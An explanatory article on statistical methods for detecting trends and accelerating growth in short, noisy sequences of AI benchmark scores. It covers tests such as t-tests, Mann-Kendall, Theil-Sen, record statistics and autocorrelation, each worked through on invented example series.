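# Detecting trend and nonlinear growth in sequences of AI benchmark scores

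## Benchmark score sequences and the shapes growth can take

Detecting trend and nonlinear growth in AI benchmark scores means using a short, noisy run of test results to decide whether AI systems are improving, how fast, and whether the pace is changing. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside evaluators use to test AI models. A benchmark score summarizes the results, usually as the share of questions a model answers correctly, and a score sequence is an ordered set of these scores. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the speed of AI progress as a question underlying both large investments and policy debates. The statistical tools for answering it are old, but most suit long, steadily rising series, and AI scores rarely form such series.

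### Releases and checkpoints

Score sequences with one entry per model release are short. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 12 frontier models (the most capable of their time) from 2019 to 2025, or roughly two a year. Different companies built the models with different data and methods, and released them on no common schedule. Coverage is also uneven. Kwa and West's organisation, METR, is a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has additions on three days in February 2026 and none between 30 September and 19 November 2025. METR warns readers not to treat its list of models as a complete record of the most capable ones. Analysts often shorten a release sequence further by keeping only models that beat every earlier one, which produces a frontier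 series that can never fall.

Scores already in a sequence can change. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The estimates changed, though most stayed within the old margins of error.

The other kind of sequence comes from inside a single training run. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in many thousands of small steps, and a developer can save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of open language models for studying these sequences. Every model was trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can match each checkpoint to the exact text the model had processed by then. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that each model has 154 checkpoints, at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000, so the spacing is even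 from step 1,000 onward. Researchers can also select checkpoints with a different spacing. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints at roughly equal intervals in the logarithm of the step.

Neighbouring checkpoints share a design, a data source and nearly all of their training, so researchers can estimate noise from the scatter in their scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) does this with the last checkpoints of a run, and finds that 20 give an adequate estimate for one open model, OLMo 2 7B. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier model to identify benchmarks too noisy to guide development. It drops BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between favouring yes and favouring no. This method doesn't work for sequences of released models, because developers don't release that many nearly identical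 models in a row.

### Accuracy, time horizon and the ECI

Percentage accuracy is the simplest measure, and it stops being useful soonest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that two models of very different ability can both score 0% or both score 100%. Evaluators respond by writing harder benchmarks, but *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so they cannot be joined into a long trend line.

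METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on tasks, mostly in software, that took them from a second to many hours. They ran each model about eight times on each task, then fitted a curve showing how the model's chance of success changes as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that curve crosses 50%. GPT-4's is about four minutes. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

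Nguyen and Fithian stress that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct physical measurement. The calculation does not use release dates, so the growth in METR's plot of horizons against dates is an empirical finding. Nguyen and Fithian also reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

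The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one estimated score per model, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other and have no maximum, but a gain of 10 points is supposed to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

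If that last correspondence held exactly and the best ECI score rose by 5 points every four months, the index would grow linearly while the time horizon doubled every four months, with the same models behind both. Whether progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the measure. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also argues that a small step in accuracy may be a large gain in capability, and that equal intervals on the ECI, as on an IQ scale, depend on modelling assumptions.

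### Five shapes of growth

In the formulas below, y is the score and t is time, though t can also stand for training steps or computing power. The other letters are constants. Each numerical example starts from a score of 10.

| Shape | Formula | Example | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | 10t | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Power-law | y = a·t^k | 10·t^2 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
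| Exponential | y = a·g^t | 5·2^t | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Superexponential (one form) | y = a/(T − t) | 30/(4 − t) | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | 100/(1 + 9^(2 − t)) | 10 | 50 | 90 |

Linear growth adds a constant amount per unit of time, while exponential growth multiplies the score by a constant factor, so its doubling time is constant. Power-law growth multiplies the score by a constant factor each time t doubles. The example rises from 10 at t = 1 to 40 at t = 2 and 160 at t = 4. Its growth factor per unit of time shrinks, from 4 to 2.25 in the table, and any rising exponential eventually overtakes it.

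In superexponential growth, the doubling time shortens. The factor in the example rises from 1.5 to 2, and the formula goes to infinity at t = 4. In a later note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors sees a good argument that horizons will eventually grow this way, because an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon and an exponential never reaches infinity. He adds that there is little data on how superexponential the growth would be.

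A logistic curve climbs towards a ceiling L and is steepest at its inflection point, t = m. Its three values in the table, 10, 50 and 90, lie on a straight line, so three points cannot determine which shape produced them. The value before them is 1.2 and the value after them is 98.8, so the early scores alone would look like explosive growth and the late ones alone would look like a stall.

Four invented series of eight scores each serve as test cases for the methods:

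| Series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Tenfold | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Late jump | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

The scores have no upper limit, so they cannot be percentages. They can naturally be read as task lengths in minutes, in which case the doubling series ends at a little over two hours and the tenfold series at about 19 years. The late-jump series follows none of the five smooth shapes, but it rises from 10 to 80, as the linear series does. All four series are free of noise, so any failure to detect their growth comes from the method.

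### Sampling error

Real scores contain noise, partly from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one draw to another. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. A model that answers half of 100 questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If it answered half of 400 questions correctly, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

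The method for computing a 95% confidence interval produces a range that contains the true value in 95% of repetitions. For a model that scores 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 40% to 60%. If two models each score near 50% on separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a gain of less than 14 points could easily be luck. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this error because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their question-level scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 5 points for the difference.

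These figures can understate the uncertainty. Miller found that true standard errors were up to three times as large as the simple ones when questions came in related groups, such as several about one passage of text. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that these intervals, which assume a bell-shaped distribution of errors, systematically fail on small specialised benchmarks.

Time horizon estimates have larger errors, and METR's margins of error have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon because models share much of this error. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon, which shifts the whole sequence down but leaves its slope nearly unchanged.

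### Fitting a straight line

The usual way to estimate a slope is to draw the line y = a + bt that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. A residual is the observed score minus the value on the line. The slope comes out as

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of t and y. For the doubling series, with t running from 1 to 8, this is 645.5/42, or 15.4 per step, and the line starts from a = −37.3. The residuals are +23 at the first score, −24 at the fifth and +42 at the eighth.

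To judge whether such a slope could be due to chance, an analyst compares it with its standard error, which depends on how widely the scores scatter around the line. For the doubling series the standard error is 3.9, and the slope is about four times as large. The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if the scores had no trend and only random scatter. Here it is 0.007, well below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 5.9 to 24.9. The p-value is not the probability that no trend exists. It is also not exact here, because the calculation treats the residuals as independent noise, but they come from fitting a straight line to a curve.

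Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. They estimated the confidence interval with a bootstrap, randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs from their data 10,000 times and measuring how much the result varied. They also reported a p-value for a single model, OpenAI's o3, which lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). They took this as a sign that progress in 2024 and early 2025 may have been faster.

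### Three ways to miss progress

An analysis can find no trend where there is one, find a trend but not its acceleration, or find growth and understate its size.

Because the jump comes late, a straight line fitted to the scores has a slope of 5.8 but a p-value of 0.13, so by the usual convention there is no significant trend despite an eightfold rise. The benchmark itself can also miss an improvement. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) considers a model that improves only within a narrow band of difficulty. If the band is no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring questions, the improvement can fall where the benchmark has no questions, and no number of repeated runs will guarantee detecting it.

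The doubling series passes the test for a trend, but the fitted line has a constant slope, while the actual gains grow from 1 to 64. Extended to a ninth step, the line gives 101, which is below the eighth score, while the series would reach 256. In real data, acceleration may be visible but unproven. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, discusses Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent speed-up could be real or a statistical artefact.

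Methods that use only the order of scores can easily understate the size of growth. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a set of Portuguese language models, uses the Spearman correlation to check which benchmarks track improvement during training. This correlation replaces each score with its rank. That suits the paper's purpose, but the linear, doubling and tenfold series all get a perfect 1, although the linear scores grow eightfold and the tenfold scores ten-million-fold. A test with too few hard tasks can also understate growth, and METR marks its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable for its 2026 task suite. In November 2026 it added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

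## Testing whether scores rise at all

A sequence of scores has a trend if it rises in a way that would rarely happen if the same scores came in random order. For example, the scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 can come in 24 orders, and only one of them rises throughout. A trend test measures how unusual the observed order would be by chance.

Much of the practical advice on short, untidy series comes from environmental science. *Statistical Methods in Water Resources* (Helsel and Hirsch, 2002), a US Geological Survey textbook, covers outliers, skewed values and gaps in the record, which also occur in AI score sequences. It stresses that each test has its own exact definition of "no trend", and that failing to find a trend does not prove there is none. The evidence may be too weak to detect one, which is a constant risk with eight scores.

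### The t-test on a slope

The t-test is the comparison of a least-squares slope b with its standard error, already made for the doubling series. It has three steps, where n is the number of scores:

s² = Σ(residual)² / (n − 2)

SE = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

t-statistic = b / SE

The analyst then looks up the t-statistic in a table to get a p-value. With eight scores, the t-statistic has to be above 2.45 or below −2.45 to reach the 5% level.

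For the doubling series, the squared residuals add up to 3,796. Dividing by 6 gives 633, so s is 25.2. The time term is √42, or 6.48, which makes the standard error 3.88. Dividing the slope, 15.37, by the standard error gives a t statistic of 3.96. The table gives the results for all four example series, where R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for.

| Series | Slope | Standard error | R² | t-statistic | p-value |
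|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 0 |
| Doubling | 15.4 | 3.88 | 0.72 | 3.96 | 0.007 |
| Tenfold | 897,000 | 453,000 | 0.39 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| Late jump | 5.8 | 3.37 | 0.33 | 1.73 | 0.13 |

Stronger growth produces a less significant result on this test. The tenfold series fails it despite rising at every step from 1 to 10 million, while the doubling series passes easily.

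Most of the misfit comes from the eighth and last score, whose residual makes up 58% of the sum of squared residuals. The fitted line reaches 4.5 million at that step, less than half the actual 10 million. To get even that close, it has to pass through 3.6 million at the seventh step, where the score is only 1 million. The t-test counts all of this misfit as noise, including the part due to curvature, so the standard error grows along with the slope. Helsel and Hirsch warn more generally that when a relationship is curved, a measure of linear association comes out weaker and less significant than it would for a straight relationship with the same scatter.

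With eight noise-free scores, a series that quadruples at every step just passes the test, with a p-value of 0.049, but one that grows fivefold fails, with 0.06. As the growth factor increases further, the t-statistic falls towards 1.73, the value for the late jump, because the final score becomes so much larger than the others. Making the jump larger doesn't change the result, because the slope and its standard error grow in the same proportion. The p-value is 0.13 whether the last score is 80 or 8 million.

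Taking logarithms of the scores first would turn the doubling and tenfold series into perfect straight lines. It would not change the R² for the late jump, because a series with only two distinct values has the same R² on any scale.

### The Mann-Kendall test

The Mann-Kendall test checks for a monotonic trend, meaning one that goes consistently in one direction but not necessarily in a straight line (*Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from the US national laboratory PNNL). The analyst compares every score with every later score and, ignoring the size of the difference, records +1 for a rise, −1 for a fall and 0 for a tie. Dividing the sum, S, by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, gives Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1.

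The sequence 10, 30, 20, 40, 50 has ten pairs. Nine rise and one falls, so S is 8 and tau is 0.8. The p-value is the share of the 120 possible orders of five scores that give an S at least that far from zero. Ten orders do, counting strong falls as well as strong rises, so the two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083.

Eight scores make 28 pairs. In the linear, doubling and tenfold series every pair rises, so S is 28. Only the order that rises throughout and the order that falls throughout are this extreme, so the p-value is 2 out of 40,320 possible orders, or 0.00005. The test therefore detects the rise in the tenfold series as strongly as in the linear one, which corrects the earlier failure. Taking logarithms, or applying any other transformation that preserves the order of the scores, does not change the result.

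Helsel and Hirsch show that the choice of test also matters in real data, using phosphorus readings from the St. Louis River in Minnesota between 1975 and 1989. A few very high readings, taken during floods, inflated the standard error of the least-squares slope, and the t-test gave a p-value of 0.43. The rank test on the same readings gave a p-value below 0.0001.

But S is 28 for all three series, so the test, like the Spearman correlation, cannot distinguish them. It also gives the late jump very little weight. The seven 10s tie with each other, so only seven pairs rise, which makes S 7 and tau 0.25. If the order were random, the 80 would be equally likely to fall in any of the eight places. It would come first or last two times in eight, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.25. For tied scores in short series, PNNL recommends the cruder rule of using the next larger S in the published table,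 which gives a p-value of 0.40.

The number of scores also limits the strength of the evidence. Four untied scores have 24 possible orders, so even a perfect rise gives a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. Reaching significance at the 0.05 level therefore takes at least five releases, and with only five, every score must be higher than the one before.

| Scores | Pairs | Two-sided p-value if every score rises | Most falling pairs possible at the 5% level |
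|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.083 | cannot reach 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.0004 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.00005 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0000006 | 11 |

An analyst who decided in advance to look only for rises could use a one-sided test, which gives a p-value of 0.042 for four rising scores. PNNL treats four scores as the minimum for this or a similar reason. Switching to the one-sided test after seeing the scores would double the actual rate of false alarms.

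With four scores, the t-test can give a much smaller p-value than the rank test. For 10, 20, 31, 40, it gives 0.0007 against the rank test's 0.083. The smaller value depends on assuming that the scores scatter around a straight line with normally distributed errors, which four scores are too few to check. Both tests also assume that neighbouring scores have independent errors, which is often untrue of training checkpoints.

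### The Theil-Sen slope

The Theil-Sen slope measures the rate of growth and is little affected by a few extreme scores. It is the median of the slopes between every pair of scores, (later score − earlier score)/(later time − earlier time). Helsel and Hirsch illustrate its resistance to outliers with the seven values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 16, 7. The least-squares slope is 1.71 because of the 16, but the Theil-Sen slope is 1 and would still be 1 if the 16 were 200.

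The linear series has a Theil-Sen slope of 10, as expected. For the doubling series, the 14th and 15th of the 28 ordered slopes are 10.5 and 12, so the median is 11.25, while least squares gives 15.4. The same ordered list gives a confidence interval from 3.75 to 24.8 at about the 97% level. For the tenfold series, the median is 69,750, about a thirteenth of the least-squares slope and less than a hundredth of the final gain of 9 million. No single slope describes that series well, and the median mostly reflects the years before the growth became large.

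For the late jump, 21 of the 28 pairwise slopes are zero, so their median, the Theil-Sen slope, is also zero. The method is designed to follow the bulk of the data, which suits a river survey, where a single extreme reading may be a flood or a faulty instrument. In a sequence of AI releases, however, the most recent score may be a breakthrough. Helsel and Hirsch caution that outliers "may be the most important points in the data set".

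The three methods would also detect the new level at different times. If every release after the eighth also scored 80, the t-test would become significant at the ninth, with a p-value of 0.027. The rank test's p-value would be 0.056 at the ninth release and 0.017 at the tenth. The Theil-Sen slope would stay at zero until the eleventh. With only two or three frontier releases a year from a developer, the slope's delay could last more than a year.

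In a short sequence, the choice between the Theil-Sen and least-squares slopes depends more on whether an isolated high score is likely to be an error or an advance than on precision. In simulations that Helsel and Hirsch describe, where a fifth of the data came from a more variable source, the Theil-Sen slope was almost 20% more precise than least squares with 36 observations, but the two were virtually equal with six.

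### Why a frontier series always rises

All three methods give meaningless results on a frontier series. Such a series can never fall, so the fitted slope is always positive and every pair rises. The rank test computes its p-value by comparing the observed order with all other orders, but the scores in a frontier series could only have come in ascending order.

Pure chance produces such series easily. Suppose that ten releases have random scores with no trend and no ties. The first is a record by definition. The second is the higher of two with probability 1/2, and the third is the highest of three with probability 1/3. In general the nth score is a record with probability 1/n, because each of the n scores is equally likely to be the highest. *Extremes and Records* (2019) adds these probabilities to get the average number of records:

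1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10 = 2.93

Ten releases with no underlying improvement still yield a frontier series of about three scores, each higher than the one before. A hundred would yield 5.2 on average. The rank test gives any five rising scores a p-value of 0.017, so an analyst who saw only the frontier would report a significant trend.

*Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) traces the theory of records to work by Chandler in 1952. The 1/n rule holds for any continuous distribution of scores, as *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) explains. Climate researchers need the rule because record temperatures occur even in a stable climate, so the number of records is evidence of warming only if it exceeds the number expected by chance.

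The same comparison works for AI releases if the analyst knows how many releases failed to set a record. Among ten scores with no trend, the probability of five or more records is 0.09, and of six or more, 0.02. Six records in ten releases would therefore be reasonable evidence of a rise, but six records from an unknown number of releases would not.

The timing of the records also helps show whether scores are rising. With no trend, records become rarer, averaging 2.9 in the first ten releases and only 0.7 in the next ten, so the frontier appears to climb quickly and then stall. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) studies the alternative, in which each score is random noise plus a steady drift. If the drift is upward, the chance that a new score is a record settles above zero, so records keep coming.

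### Testing all comparable releases

A test for trend should cover all comparable releases, even the disappointing ones, because a series of record scores shows only the gains. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracked successive generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks and made 40 comparisons between one generation and the next. Scores fell in 47.5% of them, close to the half expected with no trend. The average change, up or down, was 8 percentage points, 3.6 times what the paper's simple model of sampling error would produce. The generations therefore seem to have differed, but without improving consistently. Capability scores have risen much more steadily than these trustworthiness scores.

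*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a straight line to scores against release date on each of several capability benchmarks. The slopes ranged from 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores. The t-statistic for a slope can be calculated from this share, R², and the number of models, n, as √(R²(n − 2)/(1 − R²)). The paper has 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, and with n = 19 even an R² of 47% gives a t-statistic of 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.001.

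The remaining variation, which the t-test treats as noise, came more from real differences between models released at about the same time than from luck with the questions. After the paper removed the effect of release date, models that did better than expected on one benchmark still tended to do better on the others, with an average correlation of 0.71.

That makes it important to decide which releases are comparable. If one developer's models always score 20 and a later entrant's always score 40, the pooled scores rise although neither developer has improved. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which measures how far the one-word answers of 105 models depart from the most common ones, avoids this problem by looking for trends within each developer's line of models. It notes that newer periods might simply contain more conformist developers. Claude's answers became more conventional over its first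 nine releases, with a rank correlation of −0.53, before some later models moved back. With nine releases, a correlation must be about 0.7 in either direction to reach the 5% significance level, so even the early movement could be chance. The paper also notes that its selection of models does not separate the effects of size and generation.

Splitting releases by developer leaves very short sequences. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) handles this by combining evidence from six model families, with 22 versions in all. For each family, it calculates the rank correlation between version order and the outcome, then multiplies it by the number of steps from one version to the next. It adds up the results and compares the total with totals from random reorderings of the versions. The p-value was 0.013 for the main outcome. For a secondary outcome, how stable a model's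 choices are to changes in position, the correlation was positive in all six families and the p-value was 0.029.

When the paper gave all six families equal weight, the main p-value rose from 0.013 to 0.18. The paper defends unequal weighting on the grounds that two of the families have only two versions each, and a correlation between two points is always +1 or −1, so it shows only which version scored higher. This is a good reason to give GPT's six versions more influence. But the result is still fragile, and an analyst who chose the weights after seeing both p-values could not take the smaller one at face value.

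### What the frontier can still show

However, the frontier is often the quantity of interest. Someone preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks needs to know what the best available model can do, and a dozen mediocre releases in the same month do not make that model less capable. Including the weaker models could hide real progress if developers began to release more small, cheap models alongside their best ones.

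Whether the reply succeeds depends on why the scores vary. If the releases are equally capable and their scores differ only through sampling error, the rise in the frontier is an illusion, and the record-holder would probably score lower on a fresh set of questions. If the models really differ in ability, the best available model has improved even when the average release has not, because there are more attempts to choose from. Such a frontier would slow down unless the number of releases grew very quickly, so its early slope would be a poor guide to its later growth.

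The size of the steps can help show whether scores are rising. If ten equally capable models take a test with a standard error of 5 points, and the errors are normally distributed, the best score will be about 8 points above their true level on average. A 40-point climb in the best score over those ten releases needs an explanation other than measurement error. Unlike the 1/n rule, this argument assumes a particular distribution. *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* notes that the expected number of records is the same for every continuous distribution, but the record values depend on the distribution. If very large differences between releases are common, a large step is weaker evidence of a trend.

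An analyst can take step size into account by counting only records that beat the old best by more than a chosen margin, δ. *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model* (2020) works out how often these δ-records occur when scores have a steady drift, and counts the first score as one by convention. An analyst could set δ at the smallest gain that sampling error would rarely produce. With a margin of 20, the tenfold series has seven δ-records, the doubling series three and the late jump two, so the count registers large gains. But the linear series has only one, its first score, although it rises from 10 to 80, because no single step exceeds the margin. The choice of margin can change the answer, as can the choice of which releases to keep. Epoch AI prepared its release data in four ways when it compared fitted curves.

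## Autocorrelation and why it weakens as growth strengthens

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a sequence with a copy of itself shifted by one or more steps. The number of steps is the lag. At lag 1, autocorrelation measures whether above-average scores tend to be next to other above-average scores, and low ones next to low ones. The textbook section *Autocorrelation* explains that series with a trend usually have large positive autocorrelations at short lags, because observations close in time are also close in size. When each score is ten times the one before, however, neighbouring scores are not close in size, so autocorrelation fails to detect the trend.

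### Calculating the lag-1 value

The usual formula, which PlanetCalc's *Time Series Autocorrelation function (ACF)* gives, is

r₁ = Σ(yₜ − ȳ)(yₜ₊₁ − ȳ) / Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of all the scores. The top line adds up one product for each neighbouring pair, and the bottom line adds up the squared deviation of every score.

The linear series averages 45, so its deviations are −35, −25, −15, −5, 5, 15, 25 and 35. The products of neighbouring deviations are 875, 375, 75, −25, 75, 375 and 875, which add up to 2,625. The squared deviations add up to 4,200, so r₁ is 2,625/4,200, or 0.625.

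| Series | r₁ | r₁ after taking logarithms | Last score's share of the squared deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.63 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Doubling | 0.43 | 0.63 | 67% |
| Tenfold | 0.08 | 0.63 | 87% |
| Late jump | −0.02 | −0.02 | 88% |

For pure noise, r₁ should fall within about 1.96/√n of zero 95% of the time. MathWorks' *Confidence Intervals for Sample Autocorrelation* illustrates this rule with 1,000 values. With eight scores, the band is ±0.69, and the r₁ values of all four series fall inside it. Of the three series that grow steadily, the fastest-growing one looks most like noise because its r₁ is closest to zero.

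The last score causes this weakening. In the tenfold series, it raises the average to 1.39 million, which is above all seven earlier scores. The first six products are therefore positive, but a third of their sum is cancelled by the seventh, which is negative because it pairs a below-average score with the last one. The last score's squared deviation also makes up 87% of the denominator. As the growth factor increases, r₁ falls towards −1/56, or about −0.018, which is its value for a late jump of any size.

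Detecting slow growth with r₁ takes far fewer scores than detecting fast growth. For a perfect straight line, r₁ is 1 − 3/n, which passes the band at nine scores. For the doubling series, r₁ approaches 0.5 as the series lengthens and passes the band at 17 scores. For the tenfold series, r₁ approaches 0.1 and would need about 385 scores to pass.

Whether autocorrelation weakens as growth strengthens depends on the formula. PlanetCalc derives the usual version from one that uses two averages, one for the first n − 1 scores and one for the last n − 1. With separate averages, the linear, doubling and tenfold series all get exactly 1, because in each the next score is either a fixed multiple of the current one or a fixed amount above it. The autocorrelation of the late jump is undefined because its first seven scores do not vary. This version therefore detects all the steady growth but cannot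 distinguish slow growth from fast.

The ±0.69 band is also rough. *Time Series*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, warns against taking such bands too seriously unless the sample is quite large. For eight independent, normally distributed scores, r₁ has a mean of −0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.28. The 95% range is therefore about −0.68 to 0.43, which would make the linear series significant and the doubling series borderline.

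The Ljung-Box test combines several lags into one statistic, which Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, gives as

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ²/(n − k)

where rₖ is the autocorrelation at lag k. The textbook section *Residual diagnostics* recommends using no more than n/5 lags, which leaves one for eight scores. The p-values are then 0.035 for linear, 0.15 for doubling, 0.79 for tenfold and 0.95 for the late jump. The tests disagree about the linear series, but they all rank stronger growth as weaker evidence.

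Taking logarithms first turns the doubling and tenfold series into straight lines and restores their r₁ to 0.63. It doesn't change the r₁ of the late-jump series, which stays at −0.02, or that series' R².

### Does a fast step follow a fast step?

The autocorrelation of raw scores mostly repeats what a trend test already shows. The autocorrelation of growth rates from one step to the next can show whether fast steps tend to follow one another.

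For example, suppose a score starts at 1, doubles four times and then quadruples three times. It ends at 1,024, as it would if the same seven steps alternated, beginning and ending with a doubling. Measured in doublings, the growth rates in the first case are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.56. In the second they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.86. Autocorrelation depends on the order of the steps and doesn't measure how large they are. It is undefined for the doubling and tenfold series because their growth rates never vary.

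A positive autocorrelation can mean that one advance makes the next more likely, or that the pace changed once, as in the first case. With seven growth rates, the rough significance band is ±0.74, so even a permanent doubling of the pace would not produce a significant value.

Measurement error can make the autocorrelation of growth rates negative even when progress does not alternate between fast and slow. An unluckily low score makes the step before it look small and the step after it look large. If ability grows at a constant rate and each score has independent error, successive growth rates have an autocorrelation of −0.5. Such errors are often large in release scores, so they are an important alternative to explanations based on developers' behaviour, such as a repeating release pattern.

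### Residuals from a fitted curve

Autocorrelation in the residuals can show that a fitted curve has the wrong shape. A straight line fitted to the doubling series leaves residuals with the signs + + − − − − − +, the typical pattern when scores bend upward more than the fitted curve.

The Durbin-Watson statistic summarizes how similar neighbouring residuals are:

d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ²

where eₜ is the residual at step t. Unrelated residuals give values near 2. A value near 0 means that neighbours are very similar, and a value near 4 means that they tend to alternate between positive and negative.

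For the straight line through the doubling series, the squared changes between successive residuals add up to 3,211 and the squared residuals to 3,796, so d is 0.85. In standard tables for eight scores, a value below 0.76 is evidence of positive autocorrelation at the 5% level, and a value above 1.33 is not. Because 0.85 falls between these limits, the test is inconclusive, even though the line clearly has the wrong shape.

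The statistic is 1.34 for the tenfold series and 1.51 for the late jump, so the test flags neither fitted line. The last score is again the cause, because the huge change in the residual between the second-to-last score and the last increases the numerator. An analyst who relied on the statistic would be more confident in the worse fits.

Counting runs avoids this problem by ignoring the size of the residuals. A run is an unbroken series of residuals with the same sign. The doubling and tenfold series each have three positive residuals and five negative ones, in three runs. Those signs can be arranged in 56 orders, eight of which have three runs or fewer, so the p-value is 0.14 for both series. Eight scores are too few for this test to reject either fitted line.

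### Eight models below the curve

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a post in the Substack newsletter splained, uses an argument from runs against charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School. Mollick fitted exponential curves to percentage scores on several benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the latest eight models all scored below the curve.

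If each model were independently and equally likely to fall on either side of the fitted trend, eight in a row would land on the same side with probability 2/2⁸, or 1 in 128. The true probability is probably higher, because someone looking for patterns after seeing a chart could notice many different runs, and because models released around the same time are likely to have similar residuals. Two normally distributed residuals with a correlation of 0.8 fall on the same side about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for independent ones.

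The run is still good evidence against this particular curve, especially since it has an obvious explanation. The scores range from about 12% to 94% and can't exceed 100%, but an exponential has no upper limit. The chart's curve reached 100% at the end of 2025 and had to be cut off there.

Splained goes further and reads the chart, if taken at face value, as evidence of slowing, logistic improvement. That fairly describes the percentages, but it doesn't show that the models' underlying ability grew more slowly, because scores near a ceiling have to level off even if ability keeps rising. The run is also not enough to identify the right curve. Splained judges only by eye that a straight line would fit better than the exponential, and a logistic curve better still.

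Another chart shows the opposite pattern to the doubling series. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which no model in the chart had reached 40%, the exponential was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in between, which suggests that the scores bend upward less than the exponential does. Splained notes that nine scores make a firm diagnosis difficult. An exponential fitted the five scores on a third benchmark, GDPval, very closely, but so would many other accelerating curves.

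### Random walks with drift

Long runs also occur when the trend is right but the errors accumulate. The usual trend model adds a separate error to each score:

yₜ = a + μt + eₜ

In a random walk with drift, each score instead starts from the previous one:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ, the drift, is the average gain per step and nₜ is a random shock. Suppose the average gain is 10 points, and a model due to score 40 scores 55 instead. In the trend model, the next model should score 50, because the extra 15 points were temporary. In the random walk, the next model should score 65. A lucky set of questions is closer to the first case, and a new training method that every later model uses is closer to the second. Real AI scores probably contain both kinds of error.

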